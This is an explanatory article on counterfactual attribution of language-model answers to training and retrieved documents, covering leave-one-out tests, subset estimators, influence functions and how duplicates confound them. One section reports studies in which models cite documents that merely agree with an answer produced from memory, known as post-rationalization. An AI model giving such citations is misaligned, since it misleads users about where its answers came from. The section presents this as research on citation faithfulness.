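# Counterfactual attribution of language-model answers to training and retrieved documents, and how duplicates confound it

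## What it means for an answer to depend on a document

Counterfactual attribution traces a language model's answer to a document if the answer would have been different, or less likely, without that document. Tracing an answer to the texts the model learned from is called training data attribution, and tracing it to the prompt, the text the model receives just before it answers, is called context attribution.

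### Training, loss and retrieval

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes an answer by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of adjustable numbers.

Training sets a model's parameters by having it predict each next token in a very large collection of documents. Developers usually measure each prediction by its loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a document contains "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 after the first five words, the loss on that token is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that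 parameter increases. The training procedure uses the gradient to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more documents.

Many training documents change the same parameters, and the model stores only the combined result, with no record of which document caused which change. Parametric memory is what a model can answer from those parameters alone.

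Retrieval-augmented generation adds documents after training, without changing the model's parameters. A search system finds passages that match the user's question, and the application places them in the prompt. Hardinges and Bejan (2026), in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, argue that retrieval makes it much easier to name sources, because the application can give each retrieved chunk an identifier and have the model attach identifiers to its claims. But the model still has its parametric memory, so an answer written with retrieved passages in the prompt may depend on the passages, the training data, or both.

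### Four relations between an answer and a document

Take the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" and the answer "Warsaw". *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Curie's birth in Warsaw as an example of a fact that may appear in dozens of differently worded articles. Suppose there are three texts: a biography with the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", a history of physics that mentions she was a native of the Polish capital, and a travel guide that recommends the Marie Curie museum in Warsaw.

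The weakest relation is matching text. The biography and the travel guide both contain the word "Warsaw", and the history does not. A string search can find these matches, but the travel guide matches without giving a birthplace.

A document supports an answer if what it says establishes the claim, as the biography and the history each do. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls such sources corroborative and lists a word-for-word match, a valid paraphrase and logical entailment as different standards for corroboration. None of these standards depends on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model.

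The model generates a citation as tokens, like the rest of the answer. It cited the biography, but it could as easily have cited the travel guide.

Finally, the answer may change when the document is absent. Worledge and colleagues call a training source contributive if a model trained on everything except that source would answer differently. The same comparison works for a passage in a prompt. A document can contribute without supporting the answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that carried particular facts or grammatical patterns, then estimated which training sentences had influenced the models most. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern in question.

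### Correct and faithful citations

A document can support an answer and be cited for it without having influenced the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful if the document was also retrieved and had a causal effect on the claim. Suppose a model produces "Warsaw" from parametric memory and then cites the biography because it agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, a pattern called post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer, marker and source as in the faithful case. An earlier version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), suggests that a faithful model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out.

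Wallat and colleagues tested whether this happens in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, appended it to a document unrelated to the claim, and asked the question again. In one case they added the name "Carl Weathers" to an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that article for who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. Among the reruns that reproduced the original statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it came from an unrelated question, and 57% of the time when the model had originally marked it as relevant but not cited it.

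Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a control, they ran the same prompt without the planted words and subtracted the result. When they planted words in a retrieved but uncited passage, the model cited it for 9% to 15% of claims on three datasets drawn from Wikipedia and for 3% on one drawn from the web. The control does not explain the gap between these figures and 57%, because it is zero by construction for uncited passages. The studies differ in the model, the choice of planted words and which answers they count, so the true rate is quite uncertain, though both found the behaviour. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reached a compatible conclusion, that its citation decisions relied heavily on shallow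 cues such as matching entities.

A planting test shows that citations can follow surface words, but not where the answer itself came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where answers came from by replacing a value in the retrieved passages, such as a year, with a false one. If the model gave the false value, they counted the claim as coming from the passages, and if it gave the original value, from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. The four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of those claims, about as often as to the others. An automatic checker that judges whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

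These percentages depend on the size of the edit. For one model of about 7 billion parameters, the share from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The same model often did not use an answer it had in memory. It could produce the right value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of those.

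### The leave-one-out effect

The obvious way to test whether a document had an effect is to take it away. Let D be the full set of documents, d one document in it, and v(S) the outcome when the model has only the documents in S. The leave-one-out effect of d is

v(D) − v(D without d),

that is, the outcome with all documents minus the outcome with one removed. For a retrieved document, removal means deleting it from the prompt and running the same model again. For a training document it means training another model without it. Doing this for every training document is typically infeasible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, so most methods for training data estimate the effect instead.

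The outcome v must be a number. Most work on training data uses the loss on the answer, according to Sindlinger and colleagues. This loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, so a helpful document raises the log-probability and lowers the loss. Another option is exact match, which is 1 if the model gives the same words and 0 if it does not. A third is a score from a person or another model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any "behavior of interest" that is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, a condition that gradient-based methods require.

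The choice of measure can change whether an answer counts as depending on a document. Suppose removing the biography lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.90 to 0.60. The log-probability falls by about 0.41, a sizeable effect. But "Warsaw" is still the most likely answer, so a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer, and the effect under exact match is zero.

In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model answers that the diameter of the moon is 3,475 kilometers. If a model trained without some source answers "3,475,000 meters", exact match counts this as a change, but a judge comparing meanings does not. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the judge also counts a change, because the original figure does not follow from the new answer. They object to using the loss as an outcome because it can change substantially while the meaning stays the same,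 and they recommend more work on outcomes that compare what the answers assert. That seems right for a user who wants to know whether the answer would have been different, but log-probability is more useful for a researcher looking for faint effects because it captures changes too small to alter the answer.

The result also depends on how much of the answer is scored. Abbas and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with all the retrieved passages and with none, and used the difference to guess whether a claim came from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.79 on average at the single disputed token and 0.67 to 0.70 over the whole sentence. Averaging over the sentence weakens the signal because most of its tokens carry no information about the disputed fact.

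Methods that estimate influence from gradients are sensitive to the form of the loss. Yu and colleagues taught models made-up facts, so that they knew which documents were the true sources. In one example, a true source ranked 582nd of 1,000 documents under the ordinary loss, but first when they used gradients of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the model gives a token. The gradient of the ordinary loss equals the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − p, so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence gets a hundredth of the weight it would get under the negative log-odds.

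### Copies, and three questions that they separate

A well-known fact rarely appears in only one document. If a news site reprints the Curie biography word for word, the reprint is a duplicate. A school encyclopedia's sentence "Marie Curie was born in the city of Warsaw in 1867" is a near-duplicate, because it changes the wording only slightly. The history of physics contains a restatement, which establishes the same fact in different words. The term "copy" covers all three kinds.

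Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, study copies within long illustrated documents. They count a passage as a strict copy only if it gives the same value for the same entity by itself. "About a third" is only a loose copy of 33%, and two passages that establish a fact only when read together are not copies. In one of their documents, a survey figure of 92% appears in a chart and the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

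When a document has copies, the question of whether an answer depended on it is ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues separate three questions, which can have different answers when, for example, a prompt contains the biography and the history of physics and the model cannot answer from memory.

Neither the biography nor the history is necessary for the answer "Warsaw", because the model can still answer from either one if the other is deleted. Each document therefore has a leave-one-out effect near zero, even though each is sufficient by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

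Group removal tests whether the answer depends on the fact. It measures v(D) − v(D without C), where C is the set of all documents that state the fact. The effect is large here because the answer disappears when both texts are deleted.

Neither deletion shows which document the model used. The model may have drawn on the biography, the history or both, and the deletions could have the same results in each case.

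The zero for the biography correctly measures whether the biography was necessary for the answer, but it does not show that the answer was independent of the documents.

In practice, most models could name Curie's birthplace even with both texts removed from the prompt. Parametric memory then acts as another copy of the fact, which deleting text from the prompt cannot remove. Testing whether such an answer depends on the fact would also require removing the copies from the training data.

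### Who wants such attributions

Researchers trace behaviour to training data so they can debug models and choose better data. If a model repeats a false claim, they need to find every document that contains it, because deleting one copy would leave the others in place.

Users mostly want to check a claim, and a supporting source is enough for that. A user who trusts an answer because of where it came from also needs the citation to be faithful. But answers often have no citation. Hardinges and Bejan cite a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models had no attribution.

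Authors and publishers want credit, traffic or payment. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes measuring the value of a source of training data by retraining a proxy model without it. Copies complicate payments based on this measure. If two publishers printed the same fact and removing either one alone left the answer unchanged, neither would be paid for it, even if the model needed at least one of them to answer.

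## Retraining without a document

For a training document such as the Curie biography, the leave-one-out test has three steps:

1. Train a model on the full training set, ask it where Marie Curie was born, and record the log-probability of "Warsaw".
2. Take the biography out and train a second model from scratch by the same procedure.
3. Ask the second model the same question and subtract its log-probability from the first model's.

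Retraining without a document should leave the rest of the training unchanged. But deleting a document moves every later document up one place, which changes the batches (the groups of documents used for each parameter update). In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) instead left the removed example in place and gave its loss a weight of zero.

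### Why two runs are not enough

Training usually begins from random parameter values and takes the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two runs with different seeds produce different models, even on identical data.

Suppose the biography raises the log-probability of "Warsaw" by 0.02 on average, and that the log-probability varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10. Three runs of each kind might look like this:

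| Run | With the biography | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.31 | +0.19 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.27 | +0.02 |

A researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that the biography made the answer less likely, and one who saw only the second would estimate a benefit nearly ten times the true one. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2, or about 0.14, which is seven times the effect. If the noise follows a bell curve, one comparison gets the sign wrong about 44% of the time. Averaging over n pairs of runs divides the 0.14 by √n, so measuring one document's effect with an error half its size takes about 200 pairs.

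Fixing some of the random choices may not reduce the variation between runs much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes image classifiers trained with separate seeds for the starting parameters, the data order and the random alterations made to the images. In short training runs of 4 epochs (passes through the data), varying only the starting parameters gave 26% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. From 32 epochs on, varying any one of them gave about as much variance as varying all three. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data with little apparent influence in one run may matter in the next, so deleting it can unexpectedly reduce performance.

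Nguyen and colleagues measured how often noise hides the effect of a training example. They trained small image classifiers with and without each example, using ten seeds and the last five saved versions of each run. For each effect they computed a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the example had no effect. With 500 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average p-value was 0.69 when the starting parameters varied and 0.49 when only the batches varied. With 150 images of handwritten digits, the averages were 0.33 and 0.025, so sharing the starting parameters helped much more on the easier task. Pairs of training and test images with an effect clearly above the noise were rare, and the researchers advise using attribution only for such pairs.

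One image in 150 is a much larger share of the training data than one document is in a language model's training set. The noise is therefore probably at least as serious for most questions put to a language model, though a document with unusual content could still have a detectable effect.

If the same data can produce many different models, the question "what would the model have answered without this document?" has no single answer. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines a document's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. The simplest measure is the difference in means, but it can miss important changes. In one of the paper's toy problems, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions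 vary far more from run to run. A document could likewise make an answer more consistent without making it more likely on average.

### Averaging over random subsets

Repeating the test for every document multiplies the computation by the number of documents. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that a set of 50,000 images would need millions of training runs, and proposed a way to use each run for all the images. They train many models, each on a random subset of the data. The estimated effect of an example is the difference between the average result of the models trained on it and that of the models trained without it. Differences due to random seeds and to the other examples in each subset tend to average out.

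Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted this to text. They define the counterfactual influence of a training document x on a text x′ as

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∉ S].

- D is the full training set, and S is a random subset containing a fixed fraction r of its documents.
- A is the training procedure, so A(S) is a model trained on S.
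- M(A(S), x′) is a measure of how well that model predicts x′, which could be a held-out article or a question with its answer.
- E is an average over the random choice of S and over the randomness in training. The first average covers only subsets that contain x, and the second only subsets that do not.

Self-influence, mem(x) = infl(x ⇒ x), is a document's influence on itself. It measures how much better models predict the document when they have trained on it.

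A researcher estimates these quantities by training models on subsets S₁, S₂, … and replacing each E with the mean over the models in that group. If M is the loss, where lower is better, a helpful document gets a negative score unless the researcher swaps the two terms.

Feldman and Zhang proved that the expected squared error is at most 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t), plus a term that quickly becomes negligible, where t is the number of models and p is the smaller of r and 1 − r. This bound does not depend on the number of documents, so the same models can be used for a thousand documents or a million. For their smaller datasets, they trained 4,000 models on 70% subsets, for which the bound implies a typical error of at most about 0.035 in a probability of being correct.

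The subset estimate measures something slightly different from the leave-one-out test, which holds the rest of D fixed. The estimate averages over all training sets of a certain size that could be drawn from D, and most of these also lack many of the other documents.

The difference matters once a document has copies. Suppose a model answers "Warsaw" if it trained on at least one text that states the fact, and never otherwise. The leave-one-out effect of the biography is then 1 if it is the only such text and 0 if there is even one copy. In a random subset, each copy is missing with probability 1 − r, so the biography gets credit whenever all of its copies happen to be absent. With k copies, its influence is about (1 − r)ᵏ:

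| Other copies in D | Leave-one-out | Subsets of 25% | Subsets of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |

The subset estimate therefore assigns some influence to a document with one or two copies, but the amount depends heavily on r, which the researcher chooses for statistical convenience. A score of 0.75 also does not mean that the actual model, trained on all of D, needed the biography.

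### Counterfactual memorization

Feldman and Zhang built their estimator to test the theory that image classifiers need to memorize rare examples to do well on rare cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a self-influence of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. They also found 1,462 test images on which at least one memorized training image had a large influence, and 1,298 of these had only one such training image.

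Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate memorization of rare text from familiarity with common phrases. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections, RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 language models of 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of the documents. Their measure M was the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was correct. They rejected the simpler design of training two models that differ in one document because a single run was too noisy. Their averages were fairly stable. For all three collections, rankings from 192 of the models correlated at 0.99 or higher with rankings from all 400.

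The documents with the highest self-influence were mostly odd, with text in capitals, tables, lists, or several languages mixed together. News reports of particular events ranked next. Pages built from a template scored low, since a model could learn the template from the other pages. About 38,000 of the RealNews articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between self-influence and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a measure that ignored common text. For attribution this is a problem, since a low score may mean only that other documents contain the same information.

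Most held-out articles received almost no influence from any single training document, and the exceptions usually had a close match in the training data. The highest influence shown, 0.378, was between two articles with identical text whose web addresses differed only in "http" and "https". Two websites' versions of one wire report on Pope Benedict XVI scored 0.121, and two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game scored 0.067. Pairs scoring below 0.02 had no apparent relationship.

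They also used their own small models to estimate which training documents influenced each of 24,576 articles generated by Grover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on RealNews. A real report of Azerbaijani exchange rates for March 15 had an estimated influence of 0.18 on a generated report for April 15. This shows that the March report helps small models predict the generated text, but it is weaker evidence about Grover, because nobody retrained Grover without that report.

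The sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to current models. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, far more than developers usually use for large models. Their models began to overfit at around the fifth epoch, and self-influence grew with every additional epoch.

### Datamodels

The subset estimate treats documents one at a time. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used the same kind of data to fit an equation for all the training examples together. For one test image, they predict the result of training on any subset S′ as

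g(S′) = θ₀ + the sum of θⱼ over every example j in S′.

The equation gives each training example j one weight, θⱼ, and ignores the example's content. It predicts the margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong one. The weights were fitted to the margins of hundreds of thousands of image classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the data, by minimizing the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. This method, called LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero, which fits the expectation that most training examples don't affect the prediction for a given test image.

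The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of their weights. Ilyas and colleagues checked such predictions by retraining without groups of 10 to 1,280 images. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images, which is surprisingly high for a linear approximation of training. They also used the weights to search for small groups of training images that a model's classification depended on. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images they examined, removing roughly 200 to 250 chosen training images out of 50,000 was enough to make models misclassify the test image on average.

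Adding up weights is less reliable when there are copies. If either of two texts is enough for the answer "Warsaw", fitting the equation to random halves of the data without the penalty gives each text a weight of 0.5, the same as its subset influence. The equation correctly predicts that removing both lowers the result by 1, but it predicts that removing one lowers it by 0.5, when the true effect is 0. With three copies, each weight is 0.25, so even the prediction for removing all of them is too small, at 0.75 instead of 1. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the true relationship may not be linear, and found that the kind of removal an equation predicted best depended on the size of the subsets it was fitted to.

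A datamodel and the subset estimate describe the models that a training procedure tends to produce, not any particular model. Neither can explain an answer that one model gave because of its random seed.

Zhang and colleagues considered datamodels impractical for language models because they require so many training runs. The idea is now used mainly to evaluate methods that need less computation. For example, *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) adds up a method's scores for the documents in each of several random subsets, then checks how well the totals predict the ranking of outputs from models trained on those subsets.

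### A released training run as the control

Most researchers cannot retrain a modern language model hundreds of times, but some developers publish enough detail for others to repeat part of a training run. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a second stage, and released the data, code and saved models. The random seed determines the order of the data, so Banaei and colleagues could reconstruct exactly what the model had seen at each step of the second stage.

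They repeated that stage once, with the same starting point, data and order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents. They used AI2's released model as the control. They wanted to learn whether one can tell from a model that it trained on a given document, so they measured self-influence, meaning how much more likely the document's own text became.

They chose the documents in 7,814 pairs, matched on source, length and how well the model could already predict them. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. They define a document's gain as

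gain(d) = L_treated(d) − L_control(d),

where L is the average log-probability per token of document d. The effect of training is the gain of the inserted document minus the gain of its held-out partner, averaged over pairs.

The main sample consists of 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts that the model had not seen before, each inserted once. The effect was 0.0221 per token, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0212 to 0.0229, so the model gave each token about 2% more probability on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

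The partner arXiv papers, which neither model had trained on, still gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that came from inserting an arXiv paper. Most of the inserted text was from arXiv, and training on some papers apparently made others easier to predict. Differences in hardware and software between the two runs may also explain some of the shift, although it was largest for arXiv. An inserted arXiv paper thus gained about 0.065 in total, nearly two thirds of which would have happened without inserting it. Comparing the two models on that paper alone, without its partner, would have given almost three times the actual effect.

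Changing the seed had much less effect than inserting a document. AI2 had also released a run of the same stage with a different data order. On documents that were in neither run, the two runs differed by 0.0001 per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075, about a third of the effect of inserting a document. The seed mattered more in the results on small image classifiers, but this measurement was much easier. All the runs started from the same trained parameters, each score was averaged over a whole document, and the text tested was the document itself. The effect on a one-word answer to a question could be far smaller relative to the noise.

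Even so, the effect varied too much between documents to identify single ones reliably. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The effect was easier to detect across groups of documents, where 13 matched pairs were enough to detect it 80% of the time. After Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's further training for chat and instructions to both models, 89% of the average effect remained.

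They inserted some arXiv papers several times. The effect was 0.040 for two copies, 0.080 for four, 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32, growing almost in proportion to the number of copies. This suggests that removing one of eight copies would still lower the log-probability by about 0.02 per token, although they did not test this. On this measure, the effects of exact duplicates add up and do not mask each other.

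The negative correlation that Zhang and colleagues found seems to conflict with this, but their models had gone through the data up to 60 times, and their measure stops rising once the top guess is correct. The probability of a factual answer levels off in a similar way. If a model already gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99, adding another copy of the biography or removing one barely changes it.

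## Estimating a document's effect without retraining

Most attribution methods avoid retraining and work from one trained model and its gradients. Many are based on the influence function, a formula from statistics that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted to neural networks.

### The influence function

A document is either in the training set or out of it, and a yes-or-no choice has no gradient. The influence function gets around this by giving the document a weight that can change gradually. Training on N documents looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, so each document has a weight of 1/N. If document i gets a small extra weight ε, training looks instead for

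θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) × (the sum of ℓⱼ(θ) over all documents j) + ε ℓᵢ(θ),

where ℓⱼ is the loss on document j. Setting ε to −1/N cancels the document's weight, which amounts to removing it. The effect of a small ε follows in three steps:

1. At the original minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds εgᵢ to it, where gᵢ is the gradient of document i's loss.
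2. The parameters move by some amount Δθ until the total gradient is zero again. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and a small move changes the gradient by HΔθ. So HΔθ + εgᵢ = 0, which gives Δθ = −εH⁻¹gᵢ.
3. Let q be the gradient of the loss on the answer. The move changes that loss by about qᵀΔθ, which is each parameter's gradient times its movement, added up.

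Putting in ε = −1/N gives the estimated effect of removing the document:

loss without i − loss with i ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

The score is large when learning the document and learning the answer would push the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the average loss is flat, because the parameters can move further there before the loss on other documents rises. A positive score means that removing the document should make the model less confident in the answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same sign convention. Koh and Liang's original score has the opposite sign because it measures how adding weight to a document changes the loss on the answer.

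Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts only the last word of the sentence "Marie Curie was born in …". It gives "Warsaw" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and "Paris" the probability 1 − p. Eight of its ten training documents complete the sentence with "Warsaw", and two wrongly complete it with "Paris". The average loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where θ is about 1.39. At this minimum, the gradient of the loss is −0.2 for a Warsaw document and 0.8 for a Paris document, and H is p(1 − p) = 0.16. The answer being attributed is "Warsaw", so q is also −0.2.

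| Document removed | Formula | Estimated change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One saying Warsaw | (1/10) × (−0.2) × (−0.2) / 0.16 | +0.025 | +0.028 |
| One saying Paris | (1/10) × (−0.2) × 0.8 / 0.16 | −0.100 | −0.105 |

The estimates are close because removing one document in ten is a fairly small change, and they get worse for larger changes. The summed scores of all eight Warsaw documents predict that removing them would raise the loss by 0.2. But training only on the other two would push the probability of "Warsaw" towards zero, and the loss would grow without limit.

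### Models that have not reached a minimum

The derivation requires that training has found the single lowest point of the average loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. This holds for the one-parameter model but not for modern networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that such networks have many equally good solutions, and that training usually stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian then has zero or negative curvature in some directions, and the formula is undefined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

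Researchers usually make two repairs. They replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, a version of the curvature that is never negative for the usual loss. They then damp G by adding a small constant λ to each diagonal entry, so that no direction is completely flat. As Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, the resulting matrix, G + λI, always has an inverse. Damping also shrinks the scores. In the one-parameter example, a λ of 0.04 would lower the estimate for a Warsaw document from 0.025 to 0.020.

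The repaired formula no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect, which is the result of retraining without the document. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) identified the quantity it does estimate as the "proximal Bregman response". This is how the trained model would change if one adjusted its parameters to raise or lower the loss on a document, with penalties for moving the parameters far and for changing the model's outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which brought the method to large language models, adopts this interpretation. The proximal Bregman response is arguably sensible to measure for a user who wants to know about one particular model.

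Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a different justification, which does not require a unique minimum. They traced a document's effect through every step of training and proved that, except in directions where the loss is completely flat, it approaches the influence function if training converges to a local minimum and some further conditions hold. They argue that the influence function is better at predicting how the distribution of possible models would shift than at predicting the result of one rerun, which can end at a different solution even with a fixed seed. But developers rarely train language models to convergence, so the theorem applies only loosely to these models.

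### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. The main variants differ in what they use instead.

The simplest option is to leave it out and use the dot product qᵀgᵢ. In the one-parameter example, this would multiply both scores by 0.16 and keep their order. With many parameters the order can change, because the dot product gives too much weight to steep directions. These tend to be directions in which many documents have large gradients, so they provide little information about any one document.

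A dot product also favours documents with large gradients. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity, which removes this advantage but can favour very short texts instead. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for a fact were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They think scaling gradients to the same length gave too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

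K-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of each weight is an input to the layer multiplied by a gradient at the layer's output. K-FAC computes one matrix of averages for the inputs and another for the output gradients, then approximates the layer's curvature as their Kronecker product. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 10¹² entries with two of 10⁶. The approximation is exact only if the inputs and output gradients vary independently. EK-FAC keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one using actual gradients. Researchers have used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

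TRAK multiplies every gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. Random projections approximately preserve dot products, so the method can compare gradients and correct for curvature in the smaller space, though it loses information if the vectors are too short. It also treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values.

TrackStar also compresses the gradients. It replaces the Hessian with a matrix that records how the compressed gradients of training documents and questions vary together, and it scales the results to unit length. This reduces the weight of directions that many texts share, which helps unless the fact being traced lies along one of them.

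### Following the training path

Another family of methods uses the sequence of training steps instead of only the final model. With plain gradient descent, a document pushes the parameters when it appears in a batch, and each later step changes what remains of that push. If the document appears at step s of a run with T steps, the effect of leaving it out of that update is approximately

ηₛ qᵀ [(I − ηₜHₜ) multiplied together for every later step t] gₛ.

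Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step t, and gₛ is the document's gradient at step s, scaled by its share of the batch. In a model with one parameter, a constant curvature of 0.16 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step preserves 98.4% of the document's effect on the parameter, so about 20% remains after 100 steps.

TracIn, an early method of this kind, leaves out the product in brackets. It adds up the gradient dot products at several saved versions of the model, each multiplied by the learning rate. It doesn't require the model to have converged, but it assumes that later training neither erases nor amplifies what a document contributed. SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the curvature as constant within each. MAGIC calculates the derivative through the actual run, so it requires replaying that run exactly.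 Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their evaluation because both are hard to apply to many questions.

Path methods suit models trained in several stages better than the influence function does. The influence function treats the final parameters as the minimum of an average loss that includes the document. After developers fine-tune a model on conversations, for example, its parameters no longer minimize the loss on the web pages it saw earlier. A path method can continue the calculation from one stage into the next if the developer kept records of both.

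Reinforcement learning adds a problem, because the model generates its own training examples and removing one changes what it generates later. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the path calculation to include this. On FrozenLake, a small grid game, its scores correlated at 0.69 with the effects of deletion measured over 256 retraining runs, compared with 0.54 for TracIn. The standard error on TracIn's figure was 0.17, so the advantage is uncertain.

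Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where the path formula goes wrong. They repeated a training run exactly, except that they left one example out of one update, and compared the resulting changes in loss with the estimates. A large source of error was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. The usual formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use AdamW, which averages gradients over recent steps and scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, and these were the rank correlations with the true effects:

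| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of each step as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps remaining after the example. In the image classifiers, the AdamW formula ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly, but did much worse on early ones. This suggests it would have trouble tracing a fact that a language model learned early in a long run. The test was also fairly easy, because everything except the missing example stayed the same. Predicting the result of independent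 retraining would probably be harder.

### How researchers test the estimates

Different methods often rank the same training data differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately. Methods based on different kinds of information (gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words) had low agreement, which varied with the task. This comparison cannot show which ranking is right, so researchers mainly use three independent checks.

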